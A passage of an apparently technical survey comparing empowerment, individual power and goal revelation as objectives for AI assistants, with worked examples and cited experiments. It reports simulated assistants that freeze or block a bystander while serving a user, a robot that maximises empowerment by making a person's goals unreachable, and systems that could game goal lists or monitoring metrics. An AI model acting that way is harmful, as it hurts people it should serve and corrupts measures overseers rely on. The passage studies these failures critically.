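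Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a related idea, causal entropic forces, which push a system towards states where its possible future paths have higher entropy. This entropy also includes variety from chance. Salge and colleagues call the idea a simpler "proto-empowerment". Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes a formal link between the two ideas for continuous systems. If the agent acts only at the first step, a generalised form of empowerment corresponds to a version of causal entropic forces in which the agent controls the initial push.

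*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compared occupancy and empowerment agents in 2026. The agents lived in a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and couldn't tell whether a source held food without going there. The occupancy agent explored widely and travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. The empowerment agent went to one source and stayed nearby.

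The result is limited evidence about the two objectives because the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead. The sources are eight steps apart, so it couldn't take the far source into account from the near one. The researchers say that a horizon of ten would have taken much more computation. They also set $\beta=0$, so the experiment doesn't test whether an occupancy agent would seek out randomness. It does show that rewarding varied action can sustain long journeys that a short-horizon empowerment agent doesn't make.

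### Near-identical options

Economists and philosophers met a different problem with counting when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out three plausible axioms for comparing sets of options:

1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. Having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
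3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these axioms allow only one ranking, by the number of options. For example, the first axiom says that having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a red car. By the third, adding a blue car to each keeps them equal, so a train and a blue car offer no more freedom than a red car and a blue car. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size are equal, and the second and third axioms put larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves regard this rule as naive.

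The third axiom is the hardest to accept, because a blue car adds less choice for someone who already has a red car than for someone who has a train. One response is to group similar options and count the groups, but this needs a sharp line between similar and different. A blue train is more like a red bus than a glass of red wine, and simple grouping can't express such degrees of similarity. Other proposals measure the diversity of the whole set of options.

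Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of a count and satisfies all three axioms, so it has the same problem. If the sensor reports colour, a second car that differs only in colour counts as a full extra option.

Noise can reduce the weight of such differences. Suppose the sensor always distinguishes a train from a car but mistakes the car's colour with probability $e$. If the agent takes a car with probability $w$ and chooses its colour by a fair coin, the mutual information is $h(w)+w(1-h(e))$. Its maximum over $w$ gives an effective number of futures of

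$$1+2^{1-h(e)}.$$

The number of futures is 3 when the sensor always gets the colour right, 2.21 when it is wrong a fifth of the time, and 2 when it can only guess. When the sensor is wrong a fifth of the time, adding a blue car to a red one raises the number from 1 to 1.21, while adding it to a train raises the number from 1 to 2. The third axiom no longer holds, and similarity can vary by degrees.

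Noise in movement can have the same effect and reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent can aim for any of four adjacent cells in a corridor, and another for any of three cells that are far apart. Without noise, the first has 2 bits of empowerment and the second has 1.585. Now suppose that each agent slips one cell to the right of its target half the time. Adjacent targets can then lead to the same cell, so the first agent's empowerment drops to 1.29 bits, or about 2.45 futures. The second agent still has 1.585 bits, because no two of its targets can lead to the same cell.

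This answers the objection only when the differences that noise blurs are the ones that matter least. A sensor may barely distinguish a bottle of medicine from a bottle of poison. An accurate colour sensor, meanwhile, makes two shades of grey paint count as separate futures. A designer can add artificial noise to blur unimportant differences, but must first decide which ones are unimportant.

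## Can it be averaged over outcomes or added across agents?

Measuring empowerment in bits and counting reachable states can lead to different decisions when someone combines several values into one, for example to judge a gamble or choose which of two people to help.

### Gambles

Suppose an agent can either go to a place from which it can reach ten states, or take a gamble that leads with equal probability to a place with 100 reachable states or to a dead end with one. It will see where it has landed before it acts. The sure place gives it $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits of empowerment. The gamble gives it either 6.64 bits or 0, for an average of 3.32. The two options have the same average empowerment, even though the expected number of reachable states is 10 for the sure place and 50.5 for the gamble.

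Averaging bits gives the geometric mean of the counts, here $\sqrt{1\times100}=10$. One reason to average this way is that decisions may repeat. If the agent faces the same decision $n$ times and each choice has a lasting effect, the sure place lets it bring about $10^n$ combined results. The gamble offers 100 options in about half the rounds and one in the rest, so it also allows about $10^n$. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that gambles only once.

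Tiomkin and colleagues call empowerment a "pseudo-utility" because it is not "certainty-equivalent". In decision theory, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome someone would accept in exchange for it. Averaging a utility function is meaningful because theorists construct the function from choices between gambles. The derivation of empowerment involves no such choices, so it gives an agent no reason to be indifferent between a gamble over places and a sure place whose empowerment equals the gamble's average. Squaring empowerment would keep the ranking of sure places but could change the ranking of gambles.

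Tiomkin and colleagues add that researchers almost always use empowerment as a utility anyway, without noticeable harm. But the usual agent moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. If it knows where each move leads, only the ranking of those states matters, so the lack of harm is little evidence that empowerment can be averaged over uncertain outcomes.

The choice between counting states and measuring bits matters most when a gamble can end in death, which counts as one reachable state, or 0 bits. Suppose an agent with 1,024 reachable states can double that number at some risk of dying. If it maximises the expected count, it will accept a risk of up to about 50%. If it maximises expected bits, it will accept a risk of up to 1 in 11, or about 9%, because a 10-in-11 chance of 11 bits averages 10 bits, which it already has. Both risks seem far too high to take for twice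 as many options.

### Buttons that someone may have swapped

The gambling agent could see where it had landed. An agent that can't tell which situation it is in may have much less control.

Suppose two buttons lead to two rooms, but there is an even chance that someone has swapped the wires. If the agent can't tell, each button leads to each room half the time, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits, which is the capacity of the average of the two possible channels. If the agent can see the wiring, it can choose its room either way, so its empowerment is 1 bit, which is the average of the two channels' capacities.

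As with the lamp whose starting state was unknown, ignorance can only lower the value. Let $R$ be the situation and $K$ whatever the agent knows about it. Salge and colleagues, citing Capdepuy, state that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{free}}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(K)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(R),$$

where the agent knows nothing about the situation on the left and everything on the right, and the last two terms are averages. To prove that the left side can't exceed the right, take the action distribution that is best for the averaged channel. Mutual information is convex in the channel, so this distribution carries no more information through the averaged channel than it does, on average, through the separate ones. In each separate channel, it carries at most that channel's capacity.

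Partial knowledge gives a value in between. If a sticker shows the wiring correctly 90% of the time, each button leads to the intended room 90% of the time, and the agent has $1-h(0.1)=0.53$ bits of empowerment.

Knowing its position doesn't always increase an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy describes an agent in a corridor that can step left, step right or stay. If the corridor has two cells, stepping left always leaves the agent in the left cell and stepping right always leaves it in the right one, so its empowerment is 1 bit whether or not it knows where it is. In a corridor of three cells, an agent that starts at either end with equal probability has an empowerment of 1 bit if it knows which end it is at and 0.58 bits if it doesn't.

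The agent has to learn about its situation before it acts. If it discovers the wiring only after pressing a button, it had no way to choose its room, even though the mutual information between button and room, given the wiring, can still be 1 bit.

### Adding bits across agents

Suppose a designer can give two agents 8 options each, or give one of them 15 and the other 1. Both arrangements have 16 options in total, but adding the agents' bits gives $3+3=6$ for the equal split and $3.91+0=3.91$ for the unequal one.

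The sum exactly measures what two independent agents can bring about together. If each has 8 options, they can produce $8\times8=64$ combinations, which is 6 bits. The sum is a much weaker measure of how fairly they share control, because one agent with 64 options and another with only one also have 6 bits between them.

The sum gives little protection to an agent's last choice. Reducing someone from two options to one lowers the sum by 1 bit, and doubling another agent's million options fully offsets that loss. Small gains for many people can outweigh it too. If a thousand people each go from 1,000 options to 1,001, the sum rises by 1.44 bits.

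Adding counts protects the last choice even less, because losing it costs one option, the same as going from a million to 999,999.

### One lamp and two agents

All of this assumes that each agent's empowerment is well defined without reference to the others, but it can depend on how they act. Suppose two agents share a lamp, and each can flip it or leave it alone at the same moment. If the second agent's move is fixed and known, the first fully controls the lamp and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the second agent flips the lamp with probability 0.5, the first has 0 bits, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the first agent does. If the second agent flips it with probability 0.1, the first has 0.53 bits.

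Together, the agents have 1 bit, since the lamp has only two final states. Adding their individual values gives 2 bits if each calculation holds the other agent's move fixed, and 0 if each treats the other's move as a coin toss.

Capdepuy studied such cases as multiple-access channels, in which several senders share one output. An agent's empowerment doesn't depend on its own behaviour, but it can depend on the other agent's behaviour and on whether the agent knows what the other will do. When agents act over several steps, each can also respond to the other, so Tiomkin and colleagues expect that calculations for closely interacting agents will need to include feedback.

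Coordination can increase what agents control together. Suppose two agents can each raise a platform by one notch or leave it, so it ends at one of three heights. If each agent tosses its own fair coin to choose, the middle height comes up half the time, and the pair's joint information is 1.5 bits. Each agent alone has 0.5 bits, because it doesn't know what the other will do. If the agents coordinate to make the same choice two-thirds of the time, all three heights become equally likely and the joint value rises to $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits.

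Capdepuy searched numerically through channels with two agents, two actions per agent and four outcomes, and found none in which coordination more than doubled the joint capacity. Capdepuy conjectured that this limit holds for all channels of that size but couldn't prove it.

### Crowds

In another set of simulations, Capdepuy placed many agents on a grid whose opposite edges were joined. The agents moved at random, blocked one another and sensed only their surroundings. Their empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, which makes sense because an agent on an empty grid has nothing nearby to sense and an agent on a full grid can't move.

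Capdepuy then searched for the arrangements that gave the agents the most empowerment. The best were regular patterns, such as checkerboards or lines, depending on the sensors. But when each agent pursued only its own empowerment, the crowd formed complex structures that left many agents with little empowerment. Some got stuck in dense clusters where they could hardly move.

### An assistant and a bystander

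An assistant that tries to increase one person's empowerment can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind of training took the bystander's empowerment into account. They then compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistants with its value when the assistant acted at random.

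The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

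In some of the worst layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal, and one that could also pull them built a narrow passage and stood in it. Another never freed a bystander who started out trapped in a corner, because that wouldn't have helped the user. Assistants that served an inferred goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because its movements got in the user's way. Those that raised the user's empowerment had less reason to do so, since they already assumed in their calculations that the bystander moved at random.

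The rates of 27–56% are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper's definition counts any decrease, however small. Even if a trained assistant affected bystanders no differently from a random one, sampling error could produce a decrease in about half the layouts. The 96% rate is much harder to explain by sampling error. Yang and colleagues also measured effective empowerment, not potential empowerment, so a decrease doesn't by itself show that the bystander's capacity fell.

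Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 layouts, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They weighted both people equally and point out that the measure does not determine what the weights should be.

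### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace both the measure and the sum. They start from goals, where a goal $g$ is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Let $C_g(s)$ be the probability that the person would attain $g$ from state $s$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

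A person who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, but none of the others, has $\log_2 k$ bits.

The formula follows from seven axioms. The first four require that:

- relabelling the goals makes no difference;
- power rises continuously with each $C_g$;
- a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which one ranks higher;
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

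Power must then be an increasing function of a sum with one term, $f(C_g)$, for each goal.

The fifth axiom, a preference for reliability, requires power to increase when probability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so $f$ must curve upwards. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different outcomes between them, the sums are 2 and $4\times(1/2)^\zeta$. With the recommended $\zeta=2$, the person has 1 bit of power in the first case and 0 in the second, although empowerment is 1 bit in both.

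The sixth axiom requires that multiplying every $C_g$ by the same factor, as a delay would, never changes a ranking. Only a power function, $C_g^\zeta$, satisfies it along with the others. The seventh axiom requires power to add up over independent situations. This additivity requires a logarithm, as it did for counts of reachable states.

Treating all goals alike makes the result depend on the list of goals. Suppose a person can certainly get home and can switch the radio there on or off. If "home" is the only attainable goal on the list, replacing it with "home with the radio on" and "home with the radio off" adds 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system maximising this kind of measure could game its choice of goals.

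Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to some goal, so a person has always attained at least one and power never falls below 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement because they don't want to credit the person with a goal before anyone has acted. Power can then be minus infinity if every goal is out of reach.

Unlike empowerment, individual power takes human error into account. Suppose someone is $e^\beta$ times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other option. Heitzig and Potham show that the menu that maximizes this person's power has about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which is 19 when $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$. A longer menu lowers power, although it would raise empowerment. But even with 19 options, the person gets what they want only 53% of the time, so maximizing individual power can still lead to a lot of mistakes.

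Calculating the measure also requires an assumption about how other people behave. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals others might have. If two people share one lamp, this averaging can make the other person's move look random, even if both want the lamp on and could easily agree. Heitzig and Potham mention the option of measuring the power of groups directly but don't develop it.

### Protecting the least powerful

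To combine people's power at one moment, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},\qquad \xi>0,$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$. If $X_h=2^{I_h}$ is that person's effective number of attainable goals, each person contributes $X_h^{-\xi}$ to the sum, and the aggregate is higher when the sum is lower. With $\xi=1$, a person with one attainable goal contributes 1, a person with two contributes a half, and a person with a million contributes almost nothing.

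A delay that affects everyone equally subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power. Requiring that such a delay never changes a ranking, along with some basic axioms, leaves three kinds of rule: adding positive powers of the counts, adding bits, or adding negative powers of the counts and trying to keep the total low. Heitzig and Potham also want a transfer of bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one to count as an improvement. Only the negative powers meet this requirement, since adding bits leaves the total unchanged and adding positive powers can make the transfer look harmful.

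The table compares the three rules for two people who can attain their goals with certainty.

| Options of the two people | Sum of counts | Sum of bits | $P$ with $\xi=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 15 and 1 | 16 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
| 64 and 1 | 65 | 6 | −0.02 |
| 2 and 1,000,000 | 1,000,002 | 20.93 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 20.93 | 0.00 |

Under $P$, giving more to the person with a million options cannot make up for the other person losing their last choice, because the first person's contribution to the sum is already only a millionth.

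This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each can offset the loss, provided that $k\le2^\xi-1$. With $\xi=1$, the value they suggested in 2025, the guarantee holds for only one other person. If there are two others, raising each from two options to four is enough to offset the loss. The guarantee requires a $\xi$ of about 20 for a million others and about 33 for eight billion.

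But with $\xi=20$, one person with two options weighs as much in the sum as about a million people with four options each, so the aggregate depends almost entirely on the least powerful people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their inequality aversion may seem extreme and defend it by arguing that everyone has certain minimal rights.

The formula is also troubling when the number of people can change. Every new person with finite power adds to the sum and so lowers $P$, even if they have a million options and nobody else loses any. A system that could influence how many people are born would have an incentive to keep that number low. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large applications but don't resolve them.

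Another drawback is that $P$ doesn't add up over independent parts of life when there are several people. Suppose one person has two options at work and one at home, while another has one at work and two at home. With $\xi=1$, $P$ is −0.58 for work alone and −0.58 for home alone, but 0 for the two together, because each person has two options overall. An assistant that manages only the workplace might therefore correct an imbalance that home life already offsets.

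### Combining power over time and chance

Heitzig and Potham apply the same approach to time and uncertainty. If $P_u$ is the aggregate at time $u$, the long-term value at time $t$ is

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later times. A positive $\eta$ penalises uneven power over time, and a positive $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. Setting $\rho=1$ allows a program to compute the value recursively.

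With one person, a single moment and $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, this rule is much more cautious than averaging bits. The gamble between one and 100 options is now worth 0.99 bits, about the same as two certain options, while the sure ten options are still worth 3.32 bits. Under this rule, someone with 1,024 options should accept at most about a 1 in 2,000 risk of death to double them, compared with 1 in 11 if bits are averaged.

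The same caution can rule out worthwhile investments. Suppose a person has four options in every period, but could accept a single option for one period, perhaps while training, and have far more options afterwards. With these parameters and a discount factor below 0.75, no later gain, however large, can make up for the options lost in the first period.

Because $L$ combines everyone's power at each moment before combining the moments, it also doesn't depend on who has the power when. Suppose one person has eight options every day and another has two. If they swapped places every day, $P$ would be the same on each day, so $L$ wouldn't change, although taking turns seems fairer than a permanent gap. Combining each person's power over time first would distinguish the two cases, and Heitzig and Potham discuss a different order of aggregation in an appendix.

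## Does a higher value mean more goals can be reached?

Salge and colleagues proposed that higher empowerment often means more goals can be reached. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" says that an agent that seeks empowerment will behave in ways that help with a range of goals, even if nobody has given it one. They didn't consider the evidence conclusive. One exception is that an agent seeking empowerment won't go to a state with low empowerment, even if that is the state someone wants. They left open when seeking empowerment would help with a task that someone specifies later.

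The pre-training experiments by Schneider and colleagues support the hypothesis in one grid world. With the simpler methods, they found faster learning on average across all possible goal cells, based on 835 runs per method. Agents using DQN, which learns the value of each action, also performed better at the end of training.

A second group of agents learned to follow the maximising distribution, without heading for cells with high empowerment. They also learned faster than agents trained from scratch, though not as fast as the first group. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practice at moving around, whatever the agent is seeking. Testing every cell as a goal also favours empowerment, because well-connected cells tend to be close to the others.

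### A guarantee for random rewards

Ji and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for worlds with a finite number of states. In their setup, an agent starts in state $s$ with a set of skills it has already learned. It then finds out how much reward each state offers. Without learning new skills, it picks the existing skill with the highest expected reward and follows it until the run stops at a random time $T$.

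Each state's reward is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The variance grows with the number of states so that relabelling them doesn't change the result. If every state is split into two halves and the agent spends equal time in each, the rewards of the halves partly average out, and doubling their variance exactly offsets this.

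The agent's expected reward is

$$J(s)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \mathbb{E}\big[r(S_T)\mid Z=z\big]\Big].$$

An agent that picked a skill without looking at the rewards would get zero on average, so $J$ measures what the agent gains by choosing. The theorem gives it a lower limit:

$$J(s)\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_T\mid S_0=s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.80.$$

Information here is measured in natural-logarithm units. Each bit guarantees about 0.34 units of reward, and the guarantee is highest when the skills carry as much information as the capacity allows.

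The proof compares one skill with a random mixture of all the skills. The best skill does at least as well as the better of the two. Each has an expected reward of zero before the rewards are known, so picking the better one afterwards gives an expected reward of half the average gap between them. That gap grows with the difference between the skill's distribution over final states and the mixture's. The second half of the proof shows that skills can carry a lot of information only if these differences are large.

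The table applies the theorem to several panels. Each panel is a separate world in which only the rooms carry rewards, and every run ends in a room.

| Panel | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed reward | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reliable buttons | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 reliable buttons | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 4 buttons that work 70% of the time | 0.643 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| 16 reliable buttons | 4 | 1.37 | 7.06 |

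The guarantee is always well below the actual reward. The gap is smallest when the agent reliably controls a few states, and Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

A lower limit can't rank states, because a state with a lower guarantee may still have a higher actual reward. Ji and colleagues give an example in which three less reliable targets provide less empowerment than two certain ones but a higher expected reward. This reversal depends on the scale of the rewards. They used a variance of 2 for the two certain targets and 3 for the other three, as if each set were in a separate world. If both sets are in one world and all rewards have the same variance, the two certain targets have the higher expected reward, at 0.564 standard deviations compared with 0.550.

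The example works if the agent hits each of the three targets 80% of the time instead of about 77%. The trio then has the higher expected reward, 0.592 against 0.564 for the pair, even though its empowerment is 0.66 bits against the pair's 1 bit. So Ji and colleagues are right that higher empowerment doesn't always mean a higher expected reward, even when every state has the same reward distribution.

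### Nearby states and shared rewards

The theorem assumes that the rewards of neighbouring states are unrelated, but in a continuous world a small change in position usually changes the reward only slightly. Ji and colleagues prove that the guarantee then fails. If every skill ends within $\varepsilon$ of the same point, and the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The number of distinguishable skills can still be arbitrarily large, so empowerment has no upper limit.

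For example, suppose an agent can set a slider to any of a million positions on a track 1 millimetre long, which gives it 19.93 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the best position earns at most 0.001 units more than the worst. Another agent can set its slider only to one end or the other of a 1-metre track. It has 1 bit of empowerment, but its better position may earn a full unit more than the other.

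Adding noise can correct this if the designer knows which differences are too small to matter. With Gaussian noise of 1 centimetre, the first agent's empowerment falls to about 0.002 bits, while the second agent's stays close to 1 bit.

The guarantee also weakens when rewards favour some states over others or vary together. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance of the rewards in any direction. If that variance falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the guarantee falls to a tenth, and if the rewards don't vary at all in some direction, the guarantee falls to zero.

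The actual gain can also be zero. If 1,024 rooms always share the same reward, an agent that can reliably choose any room has 10 bits of control over the final state but gains nothing by choosing. Ji and colleagues therefore call their theorem a "partial answer" to the hypothesis.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from a list of goals instead of random rewards. A person has one of $N$ equally likely goals, and a robot acts alongside them without knowing which one. Goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\xi\mid s)$ between the person's goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$ that follows. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal, on average, by watching what happens.

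They prove that

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to S\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the closed-loop version of empowerment for whole trajectories, and the directed information $I(A\to S\mid s)$ is the part of it that the person actually uses. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

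The quantity $B(s)$ increases with individual power, the measure built from the probabilities of attaining each goal. Suppose no trajectory can satisfy two goals at once. An observer can then guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal came about, and this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. If the person fails with average probability $e$, the limit is the one that Fano's inequality set for an agent aiming at one of $N$ rooms:

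$$B(s)=\log_2N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1).$$

This is the formula without discounting and with an exponent of 1 in individual power. The limit is zero if the person fails more often than a random guess would.

On the four-button panel that works 70% of the time, all four quantities in the chain are 0.643 bits if each room is a goal. On the reliable panel, if only rooms 1 and 2 are goals, the first three quantities are 1 bit because the person has only two goals to choose between, but empowerment is still 2 bits.

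The chain shows that an agent needs high empowerment to be able to attain many different goals. But an agent can have high empowerment and still be able to attain few goals, as two examples show.

### Seven toggles and four rooms

In the first example, a person stands in a hub connected to four rooms and has four possible goals, one for entering each room. The hub also has a board with seven on-off toggles unrelated to any goal. The person can take three steps, and the robot decides whether the doors or the toggles respond.

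If the robot enables the toggles, the doors don't work. At each of the three steps, the person can flip one of seven toggles or leave the board alone, so there are $8^3=512$ trajectories, or 9 bits. If the robot enables the doors instead, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub. That makes $4\times3+1=13$ trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| What responds | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal |
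|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would enable the toggles and make every goal impossible to reach. Goal revelation is then zero because a person trying to enter a room keeps trying doors that don't respond, so their trajectory is the same whatever their goal.

The result also holds under the original definition, which uses only the final state. With three steps, the person can flip any set of up to three toggles, which gives $1+7+21+35=64$ final patterns, or 6 bits. With the doors enabled, there are five possible final positions, or 2.32 bits.

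With the trajectory measure, a board with only two toggles scores higher than the doors, at 4.75 bits to 3.70. A longer horizon widens the gap, because each step adds 3 bits to the seven-toggle board's value but less and less to that of the doors. After ten steps, the board has 30 bits and the doors have 5.36.

### A scrambled interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' second example shows that goal revelation can't substitute for attainment. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a control for each. Each control works 90% of the time, and failures look the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal only when the control works, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

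Now someone swaps the two controls, but the person keeps using them as before. A person who wants the first outcome gets the second 90% of the time, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal as often as before, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. The chance of attaining either goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and $B(s)$ falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

Empowerment also stays the same, because capacity doesn't depend on the actions' labels. This is correct in one sense, since someone who discovers the swap can use the opposite control and succeed 90% of the time again. The problem is most serious when people can't adapt, for instance because they get only one attempt or find out the result too late.

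The rearrangement matters when the labels stand for things that someone else wants, but it is harmless when an agent makes up its own labels, as in mutual information skill learning. There, the agent can number its skills in any order as long as it can tell them apart.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that an operator could estimate from the records of a deployed system. It works even if goals overlap. Let $P$ be the fraction of runs in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and $K$ the average number of goals that a run satisfies, whether or not anyone intended them. Goal revelation is then at least

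$$P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

For example, suppose there are ten possible goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and an average run satisfies two goals. A run would then satisfy a given goal by chance 20% of the time, and the limit is 1.2 bits.

An operator would still have to look at $P$ itself, because the limit would be positive, at 0.32 bits, even if people never attained their own goal but each run satisfied two others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the formula for monitoring and warn against training a system on it, because this would corrupt the measurement.

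### How often the measures agree

Both examples are deliberately extreme. To compare the measures in less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used their 50,000 random noisy panels. They treated each panel as a state and grouped the states into 1,000 environments of 50. The simulated person always took the action most likely to bring about their goal.

Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits and $B(s)$ averaged 0.274 bits, while capacity averaged 0.585 bits. Noise accounted for most of what an observer couldn't learn about the goal. In a third of the states, two or more goals also had the same best action, so an observer couldn't use the person's behaviour to tell them apart.

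Capacity and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and $B(s)$ did in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so both rates are well above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare them to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more capacity than about 98% of the states in its environment.

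They also compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.751 between capacity and goal revelation, and 0.581 between capacity and $B(s)$. $B(s)$ rises with the average chance of attaining a goal, so the second figure bears directly on the hypothesis. It means that for two states picked at random from the same environment, the one with more empowerment also offers the better average chance about 79% of the time.

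Capacity and goal revelation probably agree less in real environments, because the design leaves out both of the problems in the examples. Every outcome is a possible goal, so the person has no useless toggles. The person also always knows which action is best for each goal, so nothing is scrambled. Even so, agreement fell as the panels got larger, from a Kendall's tau of 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

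### When nobody knows the goal

Defenders of empowerment can reply that a measure without goals is what one needs when the goals are unknown. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) make this case for assistants in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. People may not know their own goals, may change them, or may act in ways that don't serve them. An assistant that infers a goal from their behaviour can therefore get it wrong and do harm by pursuing it. Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who helps a child make important decisions without dictating the best outcome.

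They trained assistants to raise effective empowerment, measured as the information that a person's current action carries about later states. One test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. The table gives average scores in three kitchens, including those of an assistant that used Du and colleagues' variance measure.

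| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment did best in every kitchen. But the one that inferred rewards did about as well as a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so we can't tell much from these results about how effective empowerment would compare with a better method of inferring goals. Myers and colleagues note that they didn't test their assistant with real people.

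The experiment also gives weak support for ignoring goals, because effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does. In the toggle example, effective empowerment would be zero for the board, because someone trying to enter a room never touches the toggles. It would be positive for the doors, so an assistant using it would choose correctly. Myers and colleagues say they aim to help people reach the states they want, not all possible states. The scrambled interface would still fool such an assistant.

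Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a person some average reward over a long enough horizon. Like the later theorem by Ji and colleagues, this result assumes that the possible rewards don't favour any state. Myers and colleagues give an everyday example where this assumption fails. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday destination, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from having children.

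Measures based on goals have a similar weakness, because someone has to specify which goals count. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines POWER as the reward an agent could obtain from a state by acting optimally, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. Suppose each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent can stay in the room it chooses. Its POWER is 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 4/5 with four, so POWER ranks these cases in the same order as empowerment. But if the only reward is in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. The later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the comparison and still prefers POWER because it depends on the rewards an agent can obtain.

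In the toggle example, too, the answer depends on the list of goals. If each of the 64 toggle patterns were a goal and the rooms were not, enabling the toggles would be the right choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the list and don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective for an AI system.

Empowerment counts every difference that the state description records, so a designer who includes seven toggles in it has already treated them as things a person might want to control, even without specifying any goals.

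The defence is also weaker than it seems because not knowing which goal a person has is different from not knowing what the possible goals are. In the toggle example, the robot doesn't know which room the person wants to enter, but if it knows they want to enter one of them, it can still work out that enabling the doors is better. A measure based on a list of goals can handle this uncertainty. The case for empowerment is stronger when nobody can say what the goals might be about, which is less common for an assistant in a kitchen than for an animal or robot in a wholly unfamiliar world.

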